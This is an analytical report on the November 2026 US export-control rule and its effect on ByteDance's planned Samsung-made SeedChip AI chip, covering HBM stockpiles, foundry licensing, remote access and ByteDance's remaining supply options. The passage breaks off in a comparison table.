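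The research firm SemiAnalysis had made a similar allegation in April 2025, reporting that older Samsung HBM, sold through a distributor, was reaching China in packages with a cheap logic die. The Taiwanese design company involved denied breaking export rules or having ties to Huawei. By September 2025, SemiAnalysis believed this flow had stopped. In February 2026, the publication AI Frontiers still described the problem as apparently contained, which was too optimistic if the November report is right.

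It is doubtful that such shipments are legal. The exclusion covers only packages whose dominant function is processing, and as TechRadar argues, that is hard to claim when nearly all of the value is in the memory. But BIS's explanation of the rule contains no test for the dominant function. A chip actually meant for processing, with modest computing power and a lot of HBM, could have specifications much like those of a decoy.

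SeedChip could be a chip of that kind. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one HBM3E unit now cost about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At that price, the four stacks in a SeedChip package would be worth about $16,000 on the black market, while Samsung might charge about $370 for the logic die. ByteDance would have a strong reason to keep the chips in its data centers, since it needs the computing power, but Samsung couldn't verify that they stayed there. The counting requirement in the license exception applies only to HBM that the seller ships as separate stacks.

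### China's stockpile and its own HBM

Before the control took effect, Chinese companies bought as much HBM as they could. SemiAnalysis estimated that China had accumulated about 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. About 7 million arrived in the month between BIS's announcement and the start of enforcement. The Korea Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* (2025) attributes the whole stockpile to Huawei and estimates that it could supply 1.6 million of the company's Ascend 910C processors. Samsung had more to lose from the control than its rivals. Analysts cited by DIGITIMES in December 2024 estimated that China accounted for 20 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue.

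At four stacks each, 350,000 of ByteDance's SeedChips would use 1.4 million stacks, about a ninth of that stockpile. But Chinese chipmakers have been drawing on the stockpile for two years, and by late 2026 they were short of HBM.

China's largest DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), is trying to fill the gap. It had begun making HBM3E in small quantities by August 2026, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported on October 28 that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Both reports can be correct if the August output was mostly samples.

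Only about 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix. If both companies spent the same amount on each stack they started, each usable stack would cost CXMT 2.3 to 3.5 times as much as it cost SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E also performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. Samsung was already selling HBM4 and had shipped samples of its successor, HBM4E.

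*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November. Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron still took nearly all of the world's HBM revenue, with Samsung's share at 33 percent in the second quarter.

In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted the United States to ease the HBM controls as part of a trade deal. The United States does not appear to have eased them by early December 2026, and press reports that autumn still described the ban on selling HBM to China as in force.

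The memory shortage affects ByteDance even through chips in which Samsung has no role. Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent by September, as memory costs complicated their efforts to increase production. Iluvatar CoreX was due to supply ByteDance.

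## The November 2026 rule and the halted shipments

On November 16, 2026, BIS filed a rule that closed the packaging routes a Samsung-made SeedChip depended on. The rule took effect on November 19, and since then Samsung has needed a US license to ship ByteDance any logic chip made at 16/14 nanometers or below, even one far too slow to count as an AI chip. The Financial Times reported on November 19 that Samsung and TSMC had told Chinese customers that some shipments would stop.

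### What changed for foundries

BIS kept the foundry presumption but changed who can overcome it. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), in the Korean trade paper Electronic Times, a foundry can no longer rely on its own transistor count or an approved packaging company's if the chip's designer is located in a listed country or has an ultimate parent headquartered in one.

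The list consists of Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. China is in all three groups, which BIS uses for national security concerns (D:1), missile technology (D:4) and arms embargoes (D:5).

Designers from these countries can now overcome the presumption only if they have approved or authorized status. ByteDance, as a Chinese company, can have neither, so nobody can rebut the presumption in its case. The approved list includes Taiwanese companies such as MediaTek and Realtek but no mainland Chinese company, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

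Suppose SeedChip were a small 5-nanometer chip of 100 square millimeters with a TPP of 700. It would have at most about 12.7 billion transistors and less than half the computing power needed to fall under 3A090. On November 18, Samsung could have packaged it in South Korea, counted the transistors and shipped it to Beijing without a license, but the same shipment would have needed a license on November 19.

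The new rule also removes the option of shipping a 3A090.b chip after notifying BIS in advance, because any chip ByteDance designs is now presumed to fall under 3A090.a.

The test can also catch designers with no connection to China, such as a startup in Singapore with only local owners, which loses the packaging routes because of its location. A design house in Germany loses them if it has a Chinese parent. A German company with a Chinese minority investor would pass the parent test, but Samsung would still have to ask about the investor, because BIS expects foundries to look into any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

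Morrison Foerster says the rule covers the design of advanced chips as well as their fabrication, but none of the main changes the firm lists would bar ByteDance from designing a chip. Instead, the designer's location and ownership determine whether a foundry needs a license to deliver the chip.

### SeedChip before and after

The table assumes that Samsung makes SeedChip at 16/14 nanometers or below, packages it in South Korea and ships it to ByteDance.

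| | Until November 18, 2026 | From November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may attest that the chip is not controlled | Samsung, or another approved packaging company, by confirming fewer than 30 billion transistors | Nobody, because ByteDance can't be an approved or authorized designer |
| Which chips need a license | Those with 30 billion transistors or more, and those whose performance puts them in 3A090.a | All of them |
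| Chips in 3A090.b | Possible without a license, after advance notice to BIS | License needed |
| Who must apply | Samsung, if the chip needed a license | Samsung, for any SeedChip |

The higher transistor limits due from 2027 for packages without HBM no longer matter to ByteDance either.

Press accounts differ on who applies for the license. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's summary of the Financial Times story, *台積電和三星據報暫停出口部分晶片至中國* (2026), says the foundries apply, while the Reuters report on TSMC says orders will stop unless the customers obtain licenses. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* explains that the January 2025 rule imposed its license requirement on foundries and packaging companies, so the legal duty falls on the shipper. Samsung would still need ByteDance's help with the application, because ByteDance knows what the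 chip is for and where it will go.

### Chips already in production

The rule gives foundries very little time to adjust. Morrison Foerster mentions a 30-day savings clause for shipments already on their way, subject to conditions, but such a clause wouldn't cover wafers still in the factory on November 19. Fabrication takes around three months, so Samsung could have started wafers in September and finished them in December under different rules.

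If ByteDance had been getting 200 wafers a month, the rate estimated earlier for 100,000 chips, about 600 wafers would have been in production when the rule took effect. On the same assumptions, they would yield about 32,000 working dies and be worth about $12 million to Samsung. Samsung could easily absorb that loss, but ByteDance would be missing almost a third of its planned first-year supply.

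Samsung may still finish the wafers and store them, but it would need a license to hand them over.

BIS gave a 90-day grace period to data centers already selling computing power to Chinese companies, not to foundries with unfinished orders. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the grace period more broadly, writing that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to obtain licenses.

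### BIS's reasons

BIS wants to keep Chinese companies from using US-based technology to train and run advanced models that could support military or intelligence work. Its examples include weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (The rule calls the technology "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order that changed the government's terminology.)

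BIS gave a narrower reason for the foundry changes. It wanted "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries. A license requirement provides that oversight even if BIS approves many applications, because the agency sees each order before the chips ship.

이 describes a more specific scheme that the rule is meant to stop. A Chinese investor sets up a shell company in Southeast Asia, which orders AI chips from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry, each below the transistor limit. The foundry's transistor count would be accurate, but the chips would still end up under Chinese control. That would explain why BIS added countries such as Malaysia to the test.

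Even without a shell company, a buyer could exploit the packaging routes by ordering many small chips, each below the transistor limit, and connecting them in a server. BIS could have dealt with that by lowering the limit. Instead, it made the designer's nationality decisive, which also covers chips that are of no use for AI.

BIS normally writes its own rules, but BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written this one and directed its release. BIS may therefore have less freedom to soften it. The government also skipped the usual notice and comment before issuing the 132-page rule, according to Johnson.

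The rule came out days after Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Chinese company, and some of those chips may have gone to China. 이 attributes the Korean foundries' trouble to the "Jensen Huang affair". The affair could well explain the rule's timing and the attention to data centers abroad, but it had little to do with contract manufacturing.

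### Remote access to data centers

Most publicity about the rule focused on renting computing power. This part also affects ByteDance, since a Chinese company that can't buy enough chips can rent them in someone else's data center.

A seller now needs a license to ship controlled AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12,000,000. In terms of Nvidia's H200, that is

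12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 chips

or about 95 servers with eight chips each. That is enough to fine-tune a model or serve a modest number of users, but far too little to train a leading one.

BIS controls the delivery of the hardware according to who will use it. It did not declare that using a computer over a network is an export, so the law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the agency's older position on cloud computing survives in a much narrower form. A data center can also need a license after the chips have arrived if it starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold. BIS will review these applications case by case.

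An operator can't avoid the threshold just by splitting the chips among several buildings. Data centers count as one if a network connects them so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. ByteDance might still rent from many unconnected sites, each with fewer than 758 H200s. That would suit inference better than training, because a few chips are enough to answer a request. But a service as large as Doubao would normally balance its traffic between sites, which could make them count as one data center.

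Data centers that were already above the threshold before publication have 90 days from November 19, or until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, or they may face restrictions on future chip purchases. They must have the license by then, not just have applied for it, so the outcome depends partly on how fast BIS processes applications. BIS also made claims about the legality of some past arrangements of this kind, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

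Besides commercial recommender systems, BIS left HBM out of the data-center control.

The rule also requires a license to ship advanced AI chips to the five added countries, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the seller files reports. The license requirement changes little for ByteDance's own subsidiaries, which already needed licenses because of their parent company. It matters more for local data-center companies that ByteDance might rent from.

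### What Samsung and TSMC stopped

The Financial Times reported that Samsung and TSMC told Chinese customers they would suspend some shipments until the US government licensed them. It named two of Samsung's Chinese customers, ByteDance and Baidu's AI chip unit, Kunlun. The halt covered only some of the chips for these companies, and nobody has established how many. The fullest account of the newspaper's report is in Korean, by 박.

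Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that TSMC had ordered a halt to affected jobs at 16 nanometers and below until the customers had licenses. Chinese designers would generally have to use its 28- and 40-nanometer processes, which are more than a decade old. Even on those processes, they could not use HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it would comply with the new regulations as applicable and that it did not comment on market rumors.

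The condition about HBM and packaging seems to go beyond the foundry presumption, which doesn't cover ordinary 28-nanometer chips. TSMC may be cautious because a slow, old-process die with a lot of HBM beside it would look much like the decoy packages that smugglers reportedly used to get memory into China.

TSMC's staff must also check a customer's major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes, including on orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. After the Sophgo case, TSMC has good reason to check more than the new rule requires. Samsung may have issued similar instructions, but no report describes them.

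A separate source with direct knowledge said some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometer process until November 19. Reuters could not verify the arrangements, but they could have been legal. Published estimates put that process at about 91 million transistors per square millimeter, so a die of up to about 330 square millimeters would have stayed below the 30-billion-transistor limit. A die that size is large enough for a usable inference chip, though a slow one compared with Nvidia's.

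The evidence for Samsung's halt is limited. Accounts appeared in several languages within two days, but they all trace back to the Financial Times. Reuters had its own sources only for TSMC.

### Whether the halted chips were SeedChips

The Financial Times story is the best public evidence so far that Samsung has made chips for ByteDance, or at least agreed to.

The chips were probably not memory. The presumption applies only to logic chips, so the November rule gave Samsung no new reason to hold back ordinary DRAM, and separate HBM stacks had needed a license since the end of 2024. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's summary also refers to processors.

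But ByteDance's chip team has also worked on server CPUs and data processing units. Both would fall under the presumption if a foundry made them on an advanced process. No public report identifies who makes them, so Samsung could have been shipping those chips while SeedChip was delayed or was made by another foundry.

If Samsung was delivering chips to ByteDance without a license before November 19, each package must have had fewer than 30 billion transistors under the old rules. A large server CPU might not meet that limit, but a data processing unit easily could. Nvidia's BlueField-3, for example, has about 22 billion transistors.

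SeedChip could have met it too, but only as a fairly weak chip. This would fit LatePost's report that ByteDance's AI chip performed below expectations, although a chip of any size can do that. It is also possible that Samsung had a license for some chips, or that it suspended deliveries that had not yet begun.

Samsung may therefore have had a ByteDance order without ever mass-producing SeedChip. The reports don't establish that the two companies signed a contract for SeedChip or that any finished chips reached ByteDance's data centers.

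Baidu's connection to AI chips is clearer because the newspaper named its AI chip unit. Baidu may also be better prepared for a halt, since it had reportedly bought logic dies from Samsung years in advance. ByteDance is not known to have a comparable stockpile.

### Phones, televisions and cars

The rule covers chips based on their manufacturing process and designer, regardless of the product they are used in. It also affects processors for smartphones, televisions and cars (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*).

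Chinese phone makers could previously get their processors cleared as non-AI chips, according to the Financial Times. The limit of 30 billion transistors made this easy for many of them. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a 2025 phone processor, has 19 billion. It now needs a license because a Chinese company designed it.

The effect on phones may be smaller than some headlines suggest. *英媒：台积电与三星公司因美国限制暂停部分对华供货* (2026), a summary by the Russian state agency Sputnik, lists Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo as companies whose phone processors TSMC makes. But many of their phones use chips designed by Qualcomm or MediaTek. MediaTek is an approved designer, so it can still vouch for a chip that ends up in a Chinese phone. The restrictions are a bigger problem for companies that design their own processors.

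An industry source told the Financial Times that the US government would probably license chips for consumer phones, but that waiting for the licenses could disrupt production considerably. Phone makers plan launches around fixed dates, so a phone whose processor arrives two months late can miss much of its selling season.

TSMC paused shipments to several Chinese and non-Chinese chip developers while it reviewed their compliance, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026). The non-Chinese developers could be designers in the five added countries, or companies whose owners TSMC still had to check.

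The car chips may matter more to Samsung than ByteDance's order. Samsung now faces the same licensing problem with Nio, BYD and other Chinese carmakers if they design their own chips.

### Reactions in South Korea, China and Washington

The Korean press worried about packaging companies as well as Samsung's foundry. Six of the 24 packaging companies on BIS's approved list are Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. Small designers without approved status had been natural customers for these packagers, which could vouch for their chips. The packagers can no longer do so for designers in China or Southeast Asia's main chip centers.

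The packagers' approval could still become more useful elsewhere once the conditions for authorized designers tighten at the end of December. A small company in South Korea or Taiwan could use an approved packager instead of applying for approved status itself, as long as the company has no parent in a listed country.

China warned the United States of retaliation over the chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times, but it is unclear what form that might take. Samsung would be exposed if China chose to punish companies that comply with the rule, because it makes a large share of its flash memory in the Chinese city of Xi'an. The rule took effect while leaders of Pacific Rim countries were meeting in Shenzhen for the APEC summit, and the timing probably worsened its reception in Beijing.

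Singapore's response was milder. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the country could help the US check how companies use AI chips and would not allow companies to circumvent export controls.

The timing was also bad for Chinese technology companies. Memory prices were at record highs, and domestic foundries such as SMIC had little spare capacity, so the companies had no obvious place to move a suspended order.

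Representative John Moolenaar welcomed the rule on the day BIS filed it. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called it an important step and said that America's best AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." The statement deals with remote access and doesn't mention foundries, although he had written to BIS about them in August.

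BIS followed only part of the advice in that letter. It rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, and with it the worldwide license requirement for the most powerful chips. But its summary of the new rule mentions only the five added countries, not the separate worldwide requirement for foundries that Moolenaar had wanted. A designer with hidden Chinese backers could therefore try operating from a country that isn't on the list, although the foundry would still have to investigate who owned the designer.

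### The first weeks

By early December, BIS had posted answers to frequently asked questions and instructions for the reports that exempt US-headquartered companies in the five added countries. It warned that the instructions might change. It does not appear to have amended the rule or announced any relief for chips already in production.

No public report shows that Samsung has received a license to ship chips to ByteDance. BIS keeps individual applications confidential, so it could grant a license without the public knowing. The first sign might be a report that deliveries have resumed.

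The rule is "interim final", which means it applies now but BIS can revise it after reading public comments, due by January 19, 2027. The chip industry could renew its 2025 request to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. The exemption would now matter much more to Chinese designers, who have no other way to get even a small advanced chip without a license. It would cover some television and car chips but not Xiaomi's phone processor. ByteDance could use it only for a SeedChip about a third of the size the old transistor limit allowed.

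## The options left to ByteDance

ByteDance can no longer get even a small advanced chip of its own design from Samsung without a US license. It can wait for Samsung to get that license, or have an American company design the chip. It can also use a Chinese foundry, buy other companies' chips or rent computing power abroad. ByteDance was already trying several of these options before the November 2026 rule, which also made some of them harder.

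### A US license for Samsung

BIS publishes the standards it uses to judge license applications. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses a license unless the applicant makes a strong case for an exception. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application without that presumption.

Applications to ship the most powerful AI chips to China faced a presumption of denial until January 15, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security moved some of them to case-by-case review. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows this review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. Two American products, Nvidia's H200 (15,832 and 4,800) and AMD's MI325X (about 20,900 and 6,000), fall below both limits. SeedChip would almost certainly do so too, since it would need a third more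 computing power than the H200 to reach the TPP limit.

But the new policy covers only exports from the United States. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), BIS kept the presumption of denial for reexports, which include shipments from a third country. A SeedChip shipped from South Korea to Beijing would be a reexport, so Samsung's application would face a presumption of denial, while Nvidia's application for a much faster chip would not.

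Under the January text, this applies even to a very slow SeedChip, because BIS now presumes that any advanced chip ByteDance designs belongs in 3A090.a. BIS may be more lenient once it sees the actual performance figures. The Financial Times' industry source expected such leniency for phone processors, but it is less likely for an AI chip meant for a Chinese data center.

Samsung could try to qualify for case-by-case review by sending the chips through the United States. Nvidia has to do this because an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment on US soil. The table compares the H200 and SeedChip on the main conditions.

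| Condition | Nvidia's H200 | SeedChip |
|---|---|---|
| TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Export from the United States | Yes, after testing there | Only if Samsung sent it there first |
| China's share no more than half of what US customers have received | Possible, because US sales are large | No, because there are no US sales |
| No delay to US orders and no foundry capacity taken from US customers | Nvidia must certify this | Hard to certify on a full production line |

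SeedChip fails on the third condition. BIS compares the total computing power of a product shipped to China with the total that customers in the United States have received for use there:

TPP shipped to China ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to US customers

Without US customers, Samsung could not send any SeedChips to China. It would have to deliver 200,000 in the United States before it could send 100,000 to China, and 700,000 before it could send 350,000. TikTok's US business could in theory use some of them, but there is no evidence that it wants them.

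BIS's summary of the rule adds that the product must have been commercially available in the United States when the rule came out. The list of certifications in the regulation doesn't include this requirement, so on a literal reading a newer chip might qualify, though it would still have to meet the 50 percent limit.

Whether Samsung could meet the condition on foundry capacity would depend on the manufacturing process. Its 4-nanometer line is full and serves American customers such as Qualcomm, so any wafer made there for ByteDance could displace one of theirs. On an older line with spare capacity, Samsung could more easily certify that ByteDance's order took no capacity from American customers.

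The US government also collects a 25 percent tariff when chips like the H200 enter the country, which gives it a share of the Chinese sales. According to Wilson Sonsini's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* (2026), the tariff applies only within two narrow performance ranges, one around the H200 and one around the MI325X. A SeedChip passing through an American laboratory would probably avoid the tariff, but this makes little difference if BIS refuses the license.

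So Samsung would have to apply under the presumption of denial. BIS can still approve the application, and the H20 is an encouraging precedent, since the government let Nvidia resume sales to China under license. Because every SeedChip now needs a license, ByteDance no longer has a legal reason to stay below 30 billion transistors. It could propose a large, slow chip with fast memory, much like the H20. But the H20 is an American product, and the government might see less reason to help a Chinese company replace American chips with its own.

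### An American designer

Under the November rule, ByteDance could still use a designer on BIS's approved list, which includes Qualcomm and Broadcom. If one of them designed the chip and vouched for it, Samsung would need a license only if the chip's actual performance required one.

Using an approved designer could give ByteDance a considerably better chip than the old packaging route did. At 4 or 5 nanometers, the transistor limit kept a SeedChip without a license to a TPP of about 1,600. An approved designer could use a much larger die. At 800 square millimeters, the chip could have a TPP of just under 2,400 and stay outside both paragraphs of 3A090. At the same size, it could also reach just under 4,736, about 30 percent of the H200's computing power. It would then fall under 3A090.b, and Samsung might be able to ship it after notifying BIS. BIS could still demand a license by letter,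 as it did for the H20.

ByteDance has been working with Qualcomm, but apparently on other chips. Chen reported in June that Qualcomm was helping ByteDance develop its next server CPU faster and secure foundry capacity for it. ByteDance wanted to finish the design by early 2027 at the latest. One source said the work might go faster because demand was urgent.

The talks about custom chips were less advanced. Three of the four people behind the report that Constantin relayed said Qualcomm would design chips for ByteDance, partly using technology from AlphaWave Semi, a high-speed connection maker that Qualcomm had bought for about $2.4 billion. One of the four mentioned video processing units, with mass production planned by the end of 2026. These chips convert and compress video, which is useful to a company with as much video as ByteDance, but they don't run language models.

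In July, *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely* (Udinmwen, 2026) described an AI accelerator that ByteDance wanted within months, with Qualcomm helping to secure foundry capacity. The article appeared eight days after Chen's report on the CPU and has the same detail about Qualcomm, so it may be based on that report, with the CPU misdescribed as an accelerator. It is therefore weak evidence that Qualcomm was working on anything like SeedChip.

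Like the Broadcom argument, this option depends on the meaning of "designer", which is undefined. If Qualcomm developed a chip and sold it to ByteDance as a Qualcomm product, Qualcomm would clearly be the designer. ByteDance's reported plan to buy data-center chips from MediaTek, another approved designer, may be this kind of sale. But Constantin describes "custom chip-design services", which sounds more like help with ByteDance's own chip, and in that case BIS could reasonably treat ByteDance as the designer.

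The November rule doesn't seem to forbid such design work, but BIS wants to oversee Chinese companies that use foreign factories, which makes the stricter reading more likely. Qualcomm and Samsung have much larger businesses to protect, so I expect they would ask BIS before going ahead.

Qualcomm would also need to be careful about what it sends to Beijing, because technology for developing a 3A090 chip generally needs its own US license, even if nobody makes the chip. That is another reason to keep the chip below the thresholds.

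This route would also be slow, because ByteDance can't relabel its existing design as Qualcomm's, and a new AI chip usually takes a couple of years to reach volume production.

### Manufacture in China

A Chinese foundry, most likely SMIC, could make SeedChip without shipping anything across a border. SMIC has 7-nanometer-class lines and a more advanced process, which TechInsights found in a Huawei phone processor in late 2025. That process was still less dense than Samsung's or TSMC's 5-nanometer processes.

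SMIC is behind largely because it can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns in a single step. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC has to print the same patterns in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and creates more chances for defects.

Moving SeedChip to SMIC would make the chip bigger. Suppose it was a 600-square-millimeter design on Samsung's 5-nanometer process, and SMIC's process is about as dense as TSMC's 7-nanometer one, at 91 million transistors per square millimeter:

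600 × 127 ÷ 91 = 837 square millimeters

This is just below 858 square millimeters, the largest area that current machines can normally print as one die. Only 61 such dies would fit on a wafer. Assuming 30 percent of them worked, each wafer would give 18 good chips, and 100,000 chips would take about 5,560 wafers, three times the estimate for Samsung. ByteDance could split the design into smaller dies to improve the yield, but this would make the packaging more complicated.

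Spread over a year, 5,560 wafers come to about 460 a month. SMIC probably has the technical ability to make that many. But ByteDance would struggle to get capacity ahead of Huawei, which needs the same production lines for its own AI chips and has more political support.

Packaging is also a bottleneck. A finished die sits on a substrate, a small layered board that connects it to the rest of the server. In September, Wang (2026) reported in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* that ByteDance was competing for high-end substrates with Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon, the processor designer Hygon and large packaging companies. Suppliers were adding capacity, but demand was growing quickly.

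ByteDance was reportedly preparing to spend 100 billion yuan (about $14.9 billion) a year on substrates by 2030. I find that figure hard to believe for substrates alone, because ByteDance's whole AI procurement budget for 2026 was a little over 160 billion yuan, but it may include other parts of the package. Either way, ByteDance seems to expect to have a great many chips packaged in China, which fits a long-term plan to rely less on foreign foundries.

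SeedChip would need memory too. Chinese HBM is still scarce, so a version made in China might have to use ordinary memory and run more slowly.

US law could still apply, because SMIC uses American equipment. In May 2025, BIS warned that companies using advanced Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, risked breaking US export law because the chips' makers had probably used US technology without a license. BIS can't easily stop a delivery from Shanghai to Beijing, but it could put ByteDance on the Entity List. ByteDance has more to lose from that than a purely domestic company, because it buys foreign chips and operates around the world.

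### Nvidia's H200

The H200 would give ByteDance far more computing power than SeedChip could have without a license. ByteDance needed permission from both governments to import it, and by November Nvidia had stopped delivering it.

BIS had started to approve sales under the January policy, but few chips arrived at first. In *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, Li (2026) reported in July that the number of licensed buyers was growing while Washington and Beijing continued to scrutinize the trade. A US license was not enough, because China wanted its technology companies to buy domestic chips.

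ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, after China began approving imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US licenses were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (Tom's Hardware) noted that those were to go to Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. An H200 uses up to 700 watts, so 100,000 would draw up to 70 megawatts, excluding cooling and the rest of the servers.

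Choosing Hong Kong makes sense under both countries' rules. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so chips sent there can qualify for case-by-case review. The same chips sent to a ByteDance data center in Malaysia would face a presumption of denial, because BIS applies that stricter policy to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China.

The allowance was large compared with the plans for SeedChip. 100,000 H200s would have as much computing power as about 990,000 SeedChips with a TPP of 1,600, almost three times the largest number of SeedChips in the February report. It is unclear how many H200s ByteDance received.

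Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that the company had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the decision raised doubts about the licensing arrangement between the two governments. The US approval appears to have remained in place, so this looks like Nvidia's own choice. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said the board recognized that national security was changing its market, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia was also under scrutiny over its sales to Megaspeed. It could resume sales to China when the pressure eases, but ByteDance can't count on that.

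Any H200s that ByteDance gets will come with conditions, several of them aimed at cloud providers. The seller has to give BIS a list of remote users who are located in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies are. The list would include most customers of ByteDance's cloud division. A cloud provider must also agree not to transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS authorizes it. It would therefore be hard for ByteDance to train an open model such as Seed-OSS on these chips and publish it for anyone to download. Using them to answer Doubao users' questions is less of a problem, because the users receive only the answers.

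### Chinese suppliers

Liu (2026) reported in June that, according to two sources, ByteDance had bought tens of thousands of AI processors from the Chinese chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX at a favorable price. This is consistent with the separate report of at least 50,000 inference chips for 2026. ByteDance was also talking to other Chinese chipmakers.

Analysts put Iluvatar in a second tier of Chinese chipmakers, along with Biren, MetaX, Moore Threads and Enflame. Huawei and Cambricon are larger, but Liu gives no order sizes for them. ByteDance has good reason to spread its orders, because a small supplier may not deliver on time and Huawei can sell its best chips to many other customers. A large buyer may also get a better price from a company that badly needs a well-known customer.

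Using several kinds of chip makes more work for ByteDance's engineers, because most AI software runs best on Nvidia's chips and engineers have to rewrite parts of it for each alternative. The rewritten software can use a chip well. DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, tuned one operation for Huawei's Ascend 950 until it reached up to 98.5 percent of the chip's theoretical maximum, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026). The operation was sparse attention, in which a model looks at only selected parts of its input, and the figure applies only to the stage when the model reads the user's request. Because the figure is relative to the Ascend 950's own maximum, the chip could still be much slower than an Nvidia chip.

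ByteDance has more direct evidence from pre-training Seed-OSS on Chinese chips. It expects to use that experience for larger training runs on the next generation of chips. Pre-training is usually harder on a system than inference, because thousands of chips exchange data constantly and a failure can interrupt the whole run. If Chinese chips can handle that, they can probably handle much of Doubao's inference. The investment bank Citic Securities expects Chinese chips to meet the needs of more large models in 2027, Yicai Global reported.

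I think this is ByteDance's most dependable option for data centers in China. The Chinese government favors it, and ByteDance doesn't need Washington's permission to order. But its suppliers depend on the same scarce foundry capacity, substrates and memory as a Chinese-made SeedChip would. BIS's warning about advanced Chinese chips also applies, and a ByteDance data center abroad would be more exposed to it than one in Beijing.

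### Computing power rented abroad

Renting computing power abroad used to be the easiest legal way for a Chinese company to use chips it couldn't buy. ByteDance doesn't publish how much it rents, so outsiders can't tell how much the November rule will affect it.

To rent as many H200s as its full allowance from data centers that lack the new license, ByteDance would need 132 unconnected sites, each at the limit of about 758. It may have to share each site's limit with other Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power for Chinese-headquartered companies from the rest, which suggests that those customers might count together toward a site's limit.

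Even above the limit, a foreign operator that wants to rent H200s to ByteDance gets case-by-case review of its license application, while Samsung's application to ship ByteDance a slower chip faces a presumption of denial. BIS may prefer renting because the chips stay outside China and the operator can cut off access.

ByteDance couldn't get the same result by building its own data centers abroad, because its subsidiaries need licenses to buy advanced chips. Trump administration officials disputed whether that requirement ever had a gap before BIS's May 2026 guidance, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

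BIS also warned that countries tolerating evasion of the new rule could face import restrictions, stricter licensing or a lower status in the export control system. The Malaysian or Thai government may therefore press local data-center operators to turn ByteDance away, even when the contract is legal.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems lets ByteDance keep renting large amounts of computing power to choose videos for users outside China, and use its other chips for language models. It would gain less by moving Douyin's recommendations abroad, because the distance would slow them down and China restricts the export of personal data.

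Renting works best for services whose users are outside China. To run Doubao on rented servers, ByteDance would have to send Chinese users' conversations abroad, which raises the same data problem. Chinese chips are therefore a better replacement for SeedChip at home, while rented capacity could support Dola overseas.

### How the options compare

The reported figures measure different things, so they don't give a simple ranking. The number of Iluvatar chips, for example, is a poor guide to their combined computing power.

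| Option | Computing power | Timing | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US license for Samsung | 100,000 chips planned for 2026, later up to 350,000; speed unpublished | No license publicly known | Low with a license, but BIS presumes denial |
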